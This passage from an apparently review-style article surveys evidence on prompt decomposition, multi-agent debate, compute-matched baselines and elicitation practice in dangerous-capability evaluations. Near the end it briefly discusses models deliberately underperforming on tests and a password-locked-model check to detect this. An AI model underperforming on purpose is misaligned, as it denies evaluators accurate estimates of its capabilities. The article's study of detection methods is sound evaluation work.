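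Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a controlled test on 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four.

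The notes could in principle have held each game's rules, because the designers had stated those rules within the same length limit. The loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record, so changing agents did not itself cause it. When only the writer of each note could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Asking for evidence or a structured ledger changed little, but access to the original material helped, as it did in Bu and colleagues' pipelines.

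The models included gpt-6.1-sol, so the problem isn't confined to small or old ones. Liu found no loss in games that a model learned within two rounds or could not learn at all. For stronger models, the loss occurred in harder games.

### The case for isolating steps

Hiding the original problem can also be useful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's written reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered sub-questions within a single call. In the other, called factored decomposition, separate calls answered the sub-questions without seeing the original question, and a final call received the original question and the sub-answers.

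The researchers tested one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. To test whether the model relied on its reasoning, they planted a mistake in one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. To test for hidden influences, they added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

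| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting with examples | 79.7% | not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate calls lowered the score by 3.8 points compared with answering them in one call, and by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. The first figure is the closest earlier estimate of the decomposition tax, but the two methods also differ in their number of calls. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated these sub-questions without fixing them.

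In return, the wrong suggestion did much less damage, because the calls that answered sub-questions never saw it. Bu and colleagues' repair could undo part of this benefit, since showing the full prompt to every step would let the suggestion back in. The planted-mistake result also has a drawback, because if the final answer depends more on the written steps, a real error in a step will change it more often. Isolation had no clear advantage when all the solved examples had "A" as the correct answer, since the methods that wrote out reasoning performed similarly in that test.

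Some of the accuracy a pipeline loses by isolating its steps may never have reflected sound reasoning. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a case where a model answered a question correctly when asked directly but could not supply the intermediate facts when given a correct decomposition. The model may have reached its direct answer through a shortcut.

Later work on faithfulness has turned to reasoning models and training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though that comparison used only one kind of misleading hint. Researchers still plant errors in reasoning steps, as in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). *Position* (2026) warns that written reasoning may still be unfaithful, and suggests using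 faithfulness tests as training objectives.

Isolation can also keep errors from spreading. He points out that a mistake in a sub-agent's context disappears when the sub-agent finishes, unless it gets into the report, while a mistake in the main agent's context stays. Suppose 2% of the items an agent takes in are wrong. A main agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of taking in no errors. If it reads ten summaries instead, the chance is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. This optimistically assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding.

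### Mistaking a bad join for a weak model

An evaluator who ran gemma-4-12B only in the isolated pipeline would record 45.0% on MATH-500, although the model can solve 86.5% of the problems in one call. The scaffold would create an elicitation gap of at least 41.5 points. Evaluators can detect such a gap with little compute by also giving the model each full problem in a single call. If the single call scores higher, the pipeline's score is not the best available estimate of what the model can do.

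Format errors can have the same effect. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the failures of AgentVerse, a multi-agent scaffold, running on Qwen-2.5-14B. In 57% of the failures on a mathematics benchmark, the system gave no final answer because a model had not followed the required format. Bu and colleagues found a similar problem with gpt-oss-20B, which scored 92.5% on LastLetter in a single call but gave a readable answer only 65.0% of the time in a pipeline.

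Cemri and colleagues also improved some multi-agent results without changing the underlying model, so a failure in such a system need not come from the model. By METR's rough standard for fair elicitation, showing every step the original task is legitimate because the same rule applies to any problem, but telling a step which relationship to preserve in one problem would be a hint.

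## How much of the gain remains when a single model gets the same compute?

A scaffold that splits a problem, tries each piece several times and repairs the result may make twenty model calls. If it beats a single call, the gain could come from the structure or from the extra calls, since a majority vote over twenty independent attempts would often beat a single call too. The original Graph of Thoughts experiments leave this partly open, because direct prompting and chain of thought cost far less there than the scaffold did. A compute-matched comparison gives the scaffold and its baseline the same number of tokens, the same number of calls or the same budget.

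The criticism began in 2023 with multi-agent debate, a scaffold in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues (2023) compared debate on GSM8K with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independently sampled answers. With the same number of generations, debate among three copies over two rounds did no better than the vote. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) covered more scaffolds and, as Tran and Kiela summarise it in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that many elaborate prompting and search strategies failed to outperform simpler baselines at equal budgets.

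Most later studies use the term "multi-agent systems". The agents are usually separate calls to one model with different prompts, so these systems are scaffolds in which some calls take the output of others as input.

### Two parts of a gain

In *PACE*, a method for making such comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the apparent gain of a scaffold as a sum:

p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G]

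Here p_A is the scaffold's accuracy, p_G is the accuracy of a single greedy run, and B is the scaffold's compute budget. The quantity f(B) is the best accuracy available within that budget to a system whose calls never receive one another's output, such as a vote or one long chain of thought. The difference f(B) − p_G is the part of the gain that compute alone could produce, and p_A − f(B) is the part due to coordination. These parts always add up to the total gain, p_A − p_G, because f(B) cancels, so the split doesn't prove what caused the gain.

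The worked example in *PACE* uses results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run had an accuracy of 0.670, and five copies that debated reached 0.715, an apparent gain of 0.045. But a majority vote over five samples reached 0.747. With the vote standing in for f(B), and with differences taken before rounding, the sum is

0.045 = −0.031 + 0.076

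The extra samples raised the score by 0.076, and discussion lowered it by 0.031. The vote only counted the debaters' first answers, so it used less compute than the debate. A better use of the full compute budget might have scored higher than the vote, which would make the estimated effect of discussion even more negative.

Discussion can lower accuracy because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose one round corrects a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If accuracy before the round is p, it changes by

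(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a / (a + b). With invented rates of 30% for corrections and 10% for spoiled answers, that threshold is 75%. A round of discussion then adds 10 points to a model that is right half the time and takes 6 points from one that is right 90% of the time. This simple model assumes that the two rates stay the same however many of the other debaters are right, which real discussions are unlikely to satisfy.

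### What "the same compute" means

Two systems can differ in thinking tokens, total tokens, money, running time, number of independent samples and use of external tools, and an experiment can rarely match all of these. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to choose which resources to match before they see the results, and proposes different tests for positive and negative claims. Researchers can claim that structure helped only if the scaffold beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. They can rule out a benefit if a baseline that used no more of those resources did equally well.

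Counting calls understates the cost of a debate, because the copies also have to read one another's answers. Suppose K copies debate for T rounds, each reading the others' latest answers, and let r be the share of an ordinary sample's tokens that belongs to the reply rather than the prompt. The debate then uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. With five copies, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 15 + 20 = 35, so a fair opponent would be a vote over 35 samples rather than five. With three copies and two rounds it is nine, although the debate makes only six calls. A baseline with an equal number of calls can therefore be too weak to prove that debate helps.

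Equal limits can hide unequal spending too. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed three methods up to 960 generated tokens per question and tested them on two models with about 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Model | Single greedy run | Three-sample vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
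| MuSiQue | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate won once, on MuSiQue with Llama. On that benchmark, debate typically used between 422 and 518 tokens, depending on the model, while the vote used between 26 and 117, so the win doesn't show that debate is better for the same number of tokens. A tight limit can also hurt debate. Its seven calls had to share the 960 tokens, which left at most 192 for an opening answer and may help explain the poor result on GSM8K with Llama.

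Beating a single model's vote is also weak evidence for a scaffold if the vote itself performs badly. On GSM8K, Ministral's vote scored 16 points below a single greedy run. Hu and colleagues read the failures and found sampled chains with nonsensical arithmetic or no readable answer. They suspect that the sampling temperature was too high for this model.

### Nine studies with stronger baselines

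Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies and checked which baseline each was compared with. Five of the studies report both a single greedy run and a sampled baseline, usually a vote, which gives 318 paired comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy run in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline.

Most of the 53 wins were already doubtful, because only about 15 had beaten the greedy run by more than chance would easily explain. The other 70 were still wins against the stronger baseline, although a sampled baseline may still have used fewer tokens than the system it was compared with.

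Across 474 comparisons, the multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points below a sampled or resource-matched baseline and beat it in only about a quarter of cases. The deficit was 1.2 points in the 114 comparisons where the researchers matched a named resource. Those comparisons come from only two studies, so the smaller deficit may reflect their tasks and systems as much as the matching.

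The average configuration also scored 3.2 points below a single greedy run, despite using far more compute. Some of these systems were probably broken. With a small Llama model, AgentVerse scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks where the same model scored between 40% and 86% with an ordinary chain of thought. *MASLab* had also found that formatting errors caused many of the AgentVerse failures it analysed. Leaving out the combination of AgentVerse and the small Llama model reduces the average deficit against the stronger baselines from 4.2 to 3.6 points.

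The nine studies are not a random sample. Six were designed as sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, and a collection of papers introducing new systems would look more favourable. Results for the same method can also differ widely between comparisons. One method was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in the paper that introduced it and 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another of the nine studies, suggests why added structure may contribute so little. It compared six systems that design their own scaffolds with a plain five-sample vote. The automatic systems cost up to ten times as much and usually did no better, except on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Many of them had settled on a form of voting themselves. Seven of the 14 final designs from one system, AFlow, ran a single prompt three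 times and combined the answers. In another system, the GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously and at once in more than 90% of cases, which left no disagreement for discussion to resolve. *PACE* notes that the comparison is biased in favour of the vote, because the reported vote score is the best of several entries.

Of the 474 comparisons, 237 concern debate among equals. These are only partly relevant to splitting and merging, because every debater receives the whole question, whereas a question-decomposition tree gives each call a different piece. Another 101 concern systems in which a central orchestrator hands out work, which is closer to splitting and merging. Those systems were 5.8 points behind on average.

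### Debate and mixture-of-agents at measured cost

*PACE* measures tokens directly in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Five copies debated for three rounds, using 19,571 tokens per question, and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 independent samples used 13,982 tokens and scored 58.1%. Debate's estimated advantage over voting was −1.5 points (95% interval −6.5 to +3.5), so debate may have helped slightly or hurt, but a large benefit is unlikely.

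In the debates, all five copies settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. When the copies instead read messages from debates about other questions, as a control, their score fell only to 55.0%, so most of the debate's accuracy didn't depend on the messages' content.

The experiment also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several calls answer the question and a later call reads all the answers and writes a new one. Graph of Thoughts used the same kind of merging to combine complete drafts of a legal agreement. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, with an interval from −11.8 to −2.8.

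Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite, and theirs is the one audited study in which structure won on average. They used the larger Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, tried many settings of each method, and estimated the running time of each from the number of calculations and the amount of memory traffic. The best scores, with up to about 20 times the compute of one chain of thought, were:

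| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one sample | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 copies, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving. The paper recommends self-consistency for compute budgets of up to about three times that of a single chain. Having the model criticise and refine its own answer used more compute than a single chain of thought but scored lower.

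The 2.7-point lead is small relative to the interval of about 3 points on either side of each score, although mixture-of-agents also did best on a second benchmark. The comparison may slightly favour the two structured methods, because each has two adjustable settings and the researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they report results on. Under the rule in *PACE*, both wins remain undetermined because the study takes compute from a curve instead of matching it on each question. They are still the best evidence that merging whole answers can beat counting them. The two mixture-of-agents experiments differ in model size and number of layers, and neither tested a model trained to reason.

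### Splitting a question under a fixed thinking budget

The closest test of splitting and merging comes from Tran and Kiela, who gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes as intermediate reasoning. A single call could use the whole budget. Each of five multi-agent designs had to divide it among its calls:

- **Sequential:** a planner writes ordered steps, separate calls carry them out in turn, and a final call combines the results.
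- **Subtask-parallel:** a planner writes roughly independent sub-tasks, separate calls solve them at the same time, and a final call merges the results.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question, and a final call combines what they write.
- **Debate:** two calls answer and criticise each other, and a final call decides.
- **Ensemble:** several calls answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

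The subtask-parallel design most closely resembles split-and-merge prompting. The test used questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several sources, and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both datasets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single call | Subtask-parallel | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
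|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 36.9 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs beat the single call, but that budget cuts the reasoning off before it becomes useful. From 500 tokens upwards, the single call had the highest average at every budget. The subtask-parallel design trailed it by 4.9 points at 1,000 tokens and by 2.7 at 10,000. That design never scored higher than the single call in the 40 comparisons with at least 500 tokens, although several of the gaps were well within the margin of error.

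Debate and parallel roles had nearly caught up by 10,000 tokens, and debate was often the best system on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both designs, each call that answers the question receives the whole question. The sequential design, which passes results from step to step, improved least with larger budgets. This is consistent with the losses Bu and colleagues measured between pipeline steps, although this experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

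These budgets, too, are upper limits. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote well under 300 thinking tokens in a typical single call and about 500 in the sequential design, so the single call scored higher with roughly half as much reasoning. The counts are approximate because Gemini's interface doesn't show all of the model's thinking. Tran and Kiela also ran several Gemini versions with no limit, and the single call usually scored slightly higher than the sequential design.

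The single call and the sequential design each answer some questions that the other misses, which average scores don't show. In the same test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both systems were right on 265 of 1,175 questions, only the single call on 124, and only the sequential design on 72. Choosing the better system for each question would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single call alone. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single call had stopped searching too early. But on 23 of the 124 questions that only the sequential design missed, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

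Hu and colleagues found an even larger potential gain from choosing the right method for each question. On MuSiQue, a perfect choice among the greedy run, the vote and debate would have scored about 14 points higher than the best single method for either model. When they used disagreement among three votes to predict when to use debate, they recovered less than 2 points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

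### An ideal reader and a real model

The information limit on pipelines, that a message M cannot reveal more about the answer than the context C it came from, leads Tran and Kiela to argue that a single call should have the advantage. The same reasoning applies to errors. Anyone who has C could write the message M, and then answer from M exactly as the pipeline would. The best possible reader of C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M:

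P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

where P_e is the lowest achievable probability of error.

The words "best possible" limit the theorem to an ideal reader. A real model may overlook a fact in the middle of a long context or follow a misleading one. It then effectively takes in a degraded version of C, and the inequality does not determine whether that version is better or worse than M. The result for any actual model therefore has to be found by experiment.

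To find where the single call's advantage reverses, Tran and Kiela damaged the context for Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue, with 1,000 thinking tokens. They deleted context tokens, masked them, replaced them with random ones, or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The single call did better when the damage was mild. When they masked or replaced 70% of the tokens, the sequential design did better, most clearly with random replacements. The sequential design didn't do better than the single call when they deleted tokens or added sentences.

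Artificial damage of this kind only approximates what happens when a model reads a long document badly. Xu and colleagues found that splitting inputs of 128,000 tokens helped on several tasks, which is more direct evidence that structure can compensate for poor use of a long context.

*PACE* applies the same theory to communication between calls. If every call gets the same prompt, their messages can't contain any information about the answer that the prompt lacks. A debate may still help by making the model process the prompt more thoroughly, but a vote or a longer chain of thought can do that as well. Messages can add information only when the calls get different evidence. Suppose each of three calls gets one random bit, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two bits reveal nothing about the answer, so an isolated call could only guess. If the calls shared their bits,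 they could always answer correctly.

### Where structure helps

The most favourable cases for a structured scaffold are therefore tasks whose evidence is spread between calls, long contexts that the model reads badly, and work that divides into parallel parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, provide the broadest evidence on parallel work. They tested 260 configurations, which combined nine models, six benchmarks for agents that use tools, and five designs. Besides a single agent, these were independent agents whose outputs the system simply joins together, agents under a central orchestrator, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid of orchestration and discussion. Changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score:

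| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | about +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% |
| WorkBench: office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
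| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft: crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all results, using several agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3%. On financial analysis, the orchestrated system raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. Crafting a wall in PlanCraft, by contrast, takes three short actions in order: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. The orchestrator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

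However, this comparison doesn't match the number of tokens used. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, and gave the single agent more rounds to make up for the multi-agent designs' parallel work. The multi-agent designs still used more tokens, from 58% more for independent agents to 515% more for the hybrid. The orchestrated design used nearly four times as many as a single agent, so extra tokens may account for some of its gain in finance. They can't explain the losses on PlanCraft, where the designs that lost also had more tokens.

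Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, or about 45%. But the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other coefficient held fixed, the turning point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

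The direction is plausible, since a capable agent makes fewer errors to correct and discussion can turn right answers into wrong ones. The 45% threshold is much less certain. WorkBench shows a small gain even though the single agent scores 62.9%, and a reanalysis in *PACE* that pooled results from four studies found no break at 45%.

Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task to suit parallel work. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and the trades of several investors. The system has to work out on which dates each investor could reach a target profit or loss, and then name the winner. GPT-5 solved 57.0% of the problems with a five-sample vote and 96.5%, at a similar cost, with a pipeline the researchers wrote. In the pipeline, one call turns the problem into a structured form, separate calls find the relevant prices and do the calculations for each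 investor, and Python code compares the results.

This is the largest gain from splitting at comparable cost in any of these studies, but prompting produced only part of it. A person who knew the task designed the split, and code scheduled the calls and made the final comparison. *PACE* therefore classes the result as having unmatched tools. A useful control would have let the single model run Python as well. The gain also depended on the model. The same pipeline raised the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1% but did not improve GPT-4o, which continued to misread prices and miscalculate.

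Evidence that starts out divided is harder to use than the theory suggests. In a second experiment in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. Every copy saw the same four facts favouring the wrong candidate, plus two of the six facts favouring the right one. A vote over 30 isolated calls was right 1.0% of the time, and debate with nearly the same number of tokens was right 18.2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and copies that read messages from unrelated problems scored 24.8%. Every copy mentioned all the private facts it held in only 6% of the problems. When a single call received all the evidence, the same model chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens instead of more than 23,000.

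## Why do capability evaluators use scaffolds, and how much effort is enough?

A complex scaffold often adds little once a single model gets the same compute. Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities use scaffolds anyway, because they want to know what a model could do for a determined user, who can pay for extra compute too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Decisions about releasing and securing a model depend on what capable people could do with it.
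2. A bare prompt often shows less than that.
3. Users can add scaffolds after release.
4. A test should therefore include scaffolds, or allow for them in some other way.

### From a test score to a safety decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such tests. A developer can argue that a model doesn't need costly safeguards because it lacks the capability to cause severe harm, but that argument fails if the test missed a capability.

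Even a modest gain can change the decision. METR's example protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each later level covers times four times as long. The evaluator adds up the average success rates at all levels to get L, and converts the sum into a "horizon" in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds on 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% of the tasks at the first four levels and on none at higher levels. Then L is 2.8 and the horizon is 49 minutes. If a scaffold adds ten percentage points at the second, third and fourth levels, L rises to 3.1 and the horizon to 74 minutes. METR considers substantial catastrophic risk unlikely below one hour, a limit it calls very conservative, and the scaffold raises this model's horizon above that limit.

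Shah and colleagues support the claim about bare prompts with a result from Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised scores on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to 20 times with techniques that included tools and chain of thought. But scaffolds can also lower scores. In its guidelines, METR therefore tells evaluators with several versions of a scaffold or model to use the one that performs best.

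Adding a scaffold after release is cheap. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, which few organisations could afford, but the prompting and agent techniques it surveys needed no further training. A developer that releases a model after a weak test may learn of a better technique only when users find it.

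METR gives another reason for active elicitation. A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping the underlying ability, and this is harder to do when the evaluator works to improve the model's score.

Evaluators can either build a strong scaffold or add a safety margin to the result from a weaker one. Davidson and colleagues propose such a margin, with protective measures starting below the capability level considered dangerous. To choose its size, evaluators have to estimate how much future scaffolds could improve performance, so they need elicitation experiments either way.

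In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) points out that elicitation doesn't always aim at the upper limit of a model's ability. A company choosing a customer-service model needs to know how it performs in ordinary use, and results from an expensive scaffold that the company will never run would be misleading.

### No natural stopping point

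Someone can always find another way to improve a score. Shah and colleagues aim for about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. They think doing more would be safe, but probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They conclude that the right amount is still an open question.

METR's guidelines offer a practical stopping rule. They use a development set of tasks for improving the scaffold and a separate test set for the final score:

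1. Run the model on the development set and identify the main causes of failure.
2. Change the prompts, tools or scaffold, or train the model further, to remove them.
3. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and the work has dealt with either every major type of failure or the five most important causes, with new types still appearing.
4. Run the test set. Fix spurious failures there as well, but leave the real ones.

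The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result greatly. METR doesn't require them to rule out a lucky discovery, since another team trying a hundred strategies might find one that brings a large gain within a week. It suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve the result.

METR also describes a way to test the elicitation process. Researchers train a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then run the process without the password. If the final score stays well below the model's known ability, the process has failed to elicit some of that ability. METR doesn't require this check.

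Money and time also limit how much effort evaluators can put in. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The compute budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets an elicitation standard for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on having the most advanced capabilities. Developers that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with techniques such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra compute at test time. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could do and the scaffolds and tools that the model is likely to have in real products. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. It also requires enough engineering support to find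 bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score.

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice, so a scaffold that met the standard in 2025 may fall short later. The standard can also require more than Shah and colleagues' comparison with a bad actor, because a signatory has to test with the best available scaffold, which an unskilled misuser could not build. Signing is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

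Companies' own rules leave more room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that commits its developer to fine-tuning the model or giving it a strong scaffold, such as a multi-agent set-up or whichever tools work best. The developer should then extrapolate to the resources of the people it is worried about. The paper scores this part of the framework at 75%, partly because the text doesn't specify those resources.

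Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with the practices that eight developers reported. These practices include using flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

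### Tuning to the test

An evaluator who tries many scaffolds and reports the best score will overstate the model's accuracy, even if none of the scaffolds helps. Suppose 20 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator runs each on 100 tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%. The inflation is smaller if the scaffolds tend to fail on the same tasks.

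NAAIMES describes tuning on the data used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts:

| Part | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2 to 5 items | trying things by hand and reading the replies |
| Tuning set | 70–80% of items | choosing prompts, settings and other elicitation methods |
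| Evaluation set | 20–30% of items | the final score only |

On a benchmark of 200 questions, a 25% evaluation set contains only 50. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about seven percentage points, which could hide a scaffold's entire effect. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items matters more than the share, so evaluators with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller part of it.

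METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting, especially if the kinds of failures also differ between the two sets. It treats frequent failures on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation.

METR's procedure has a weak point here because it lets evaluators fix spurious failures during the final test or count those runs as successes. METR's *Resources* page acknowledges that this can overestimate a model if evaluators misclassify real failures as spurious. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by making the opposite mistake. To limit this discretion, the guidelines propose that a third party read the transcripts of failed runs and check the evaluators' classifications.

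### Crediting the model with the evaluator's work

Much of the ability a test measures can come from a plan written by a person, like the one for sorting digits in Graph of Thoughts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes published scores in general as a mix of what the model can do and what the scaffold lets it do.

This matters less for judging misuse, if an attacker could write the same plan, than for comparing two models that ran with different plans.

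UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent different kinds of attacker, who vary in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the compute they have for methods such as multi-agent scaffolds. One model can therefore have several relevant scores, perhaps one for a novice with a chat window and another for a well-funded team with its own scaffold.

Many failures don't fit neatly into METR's categories of spurious and real, so its guidelines include "tradeoffs", failures that are easy to fix for one kind of task but whose fix may cause problems on another. An agent that carefully checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that never checks may submit mistakes. METR also lists summaries that are too short and omit important information, and Bu and colleagues' pipelines lost much of their accuracy for the same reason. Longer summaries would keep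 the information but could fill the context window. Evaluators may treat a tradeoff as spurious, or tune for it on the development set and accept the failures that remain.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare in percentage points. Davidson and colleagues convert them into a common unit by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches score p alone and p* with a technique, and C′ is the training compute needed to reach p* without the technique, then

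compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Both amounts assume that the developer uses the training compute as efficiently as possible.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40% on a benchmark, and a model from the same family with ten times the training compute scores 60%. A scaffold raises the smaller model's score to 54%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase adds 20 points, so the scaffold's 14-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(14/20), or about 5. On a benchmark where a tenfold increase adds 35 points, the same gain would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(14/35), or about 2.5.

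Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they used often let them estimate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. They estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

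These are their figures for the techniques closest to prompt scaffolds:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) | over 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |
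| Tree of Thoughts | not enough data | 100 times |
| Parsel, which splits a program into functions | not enough data | not given |
| Trained scorer choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

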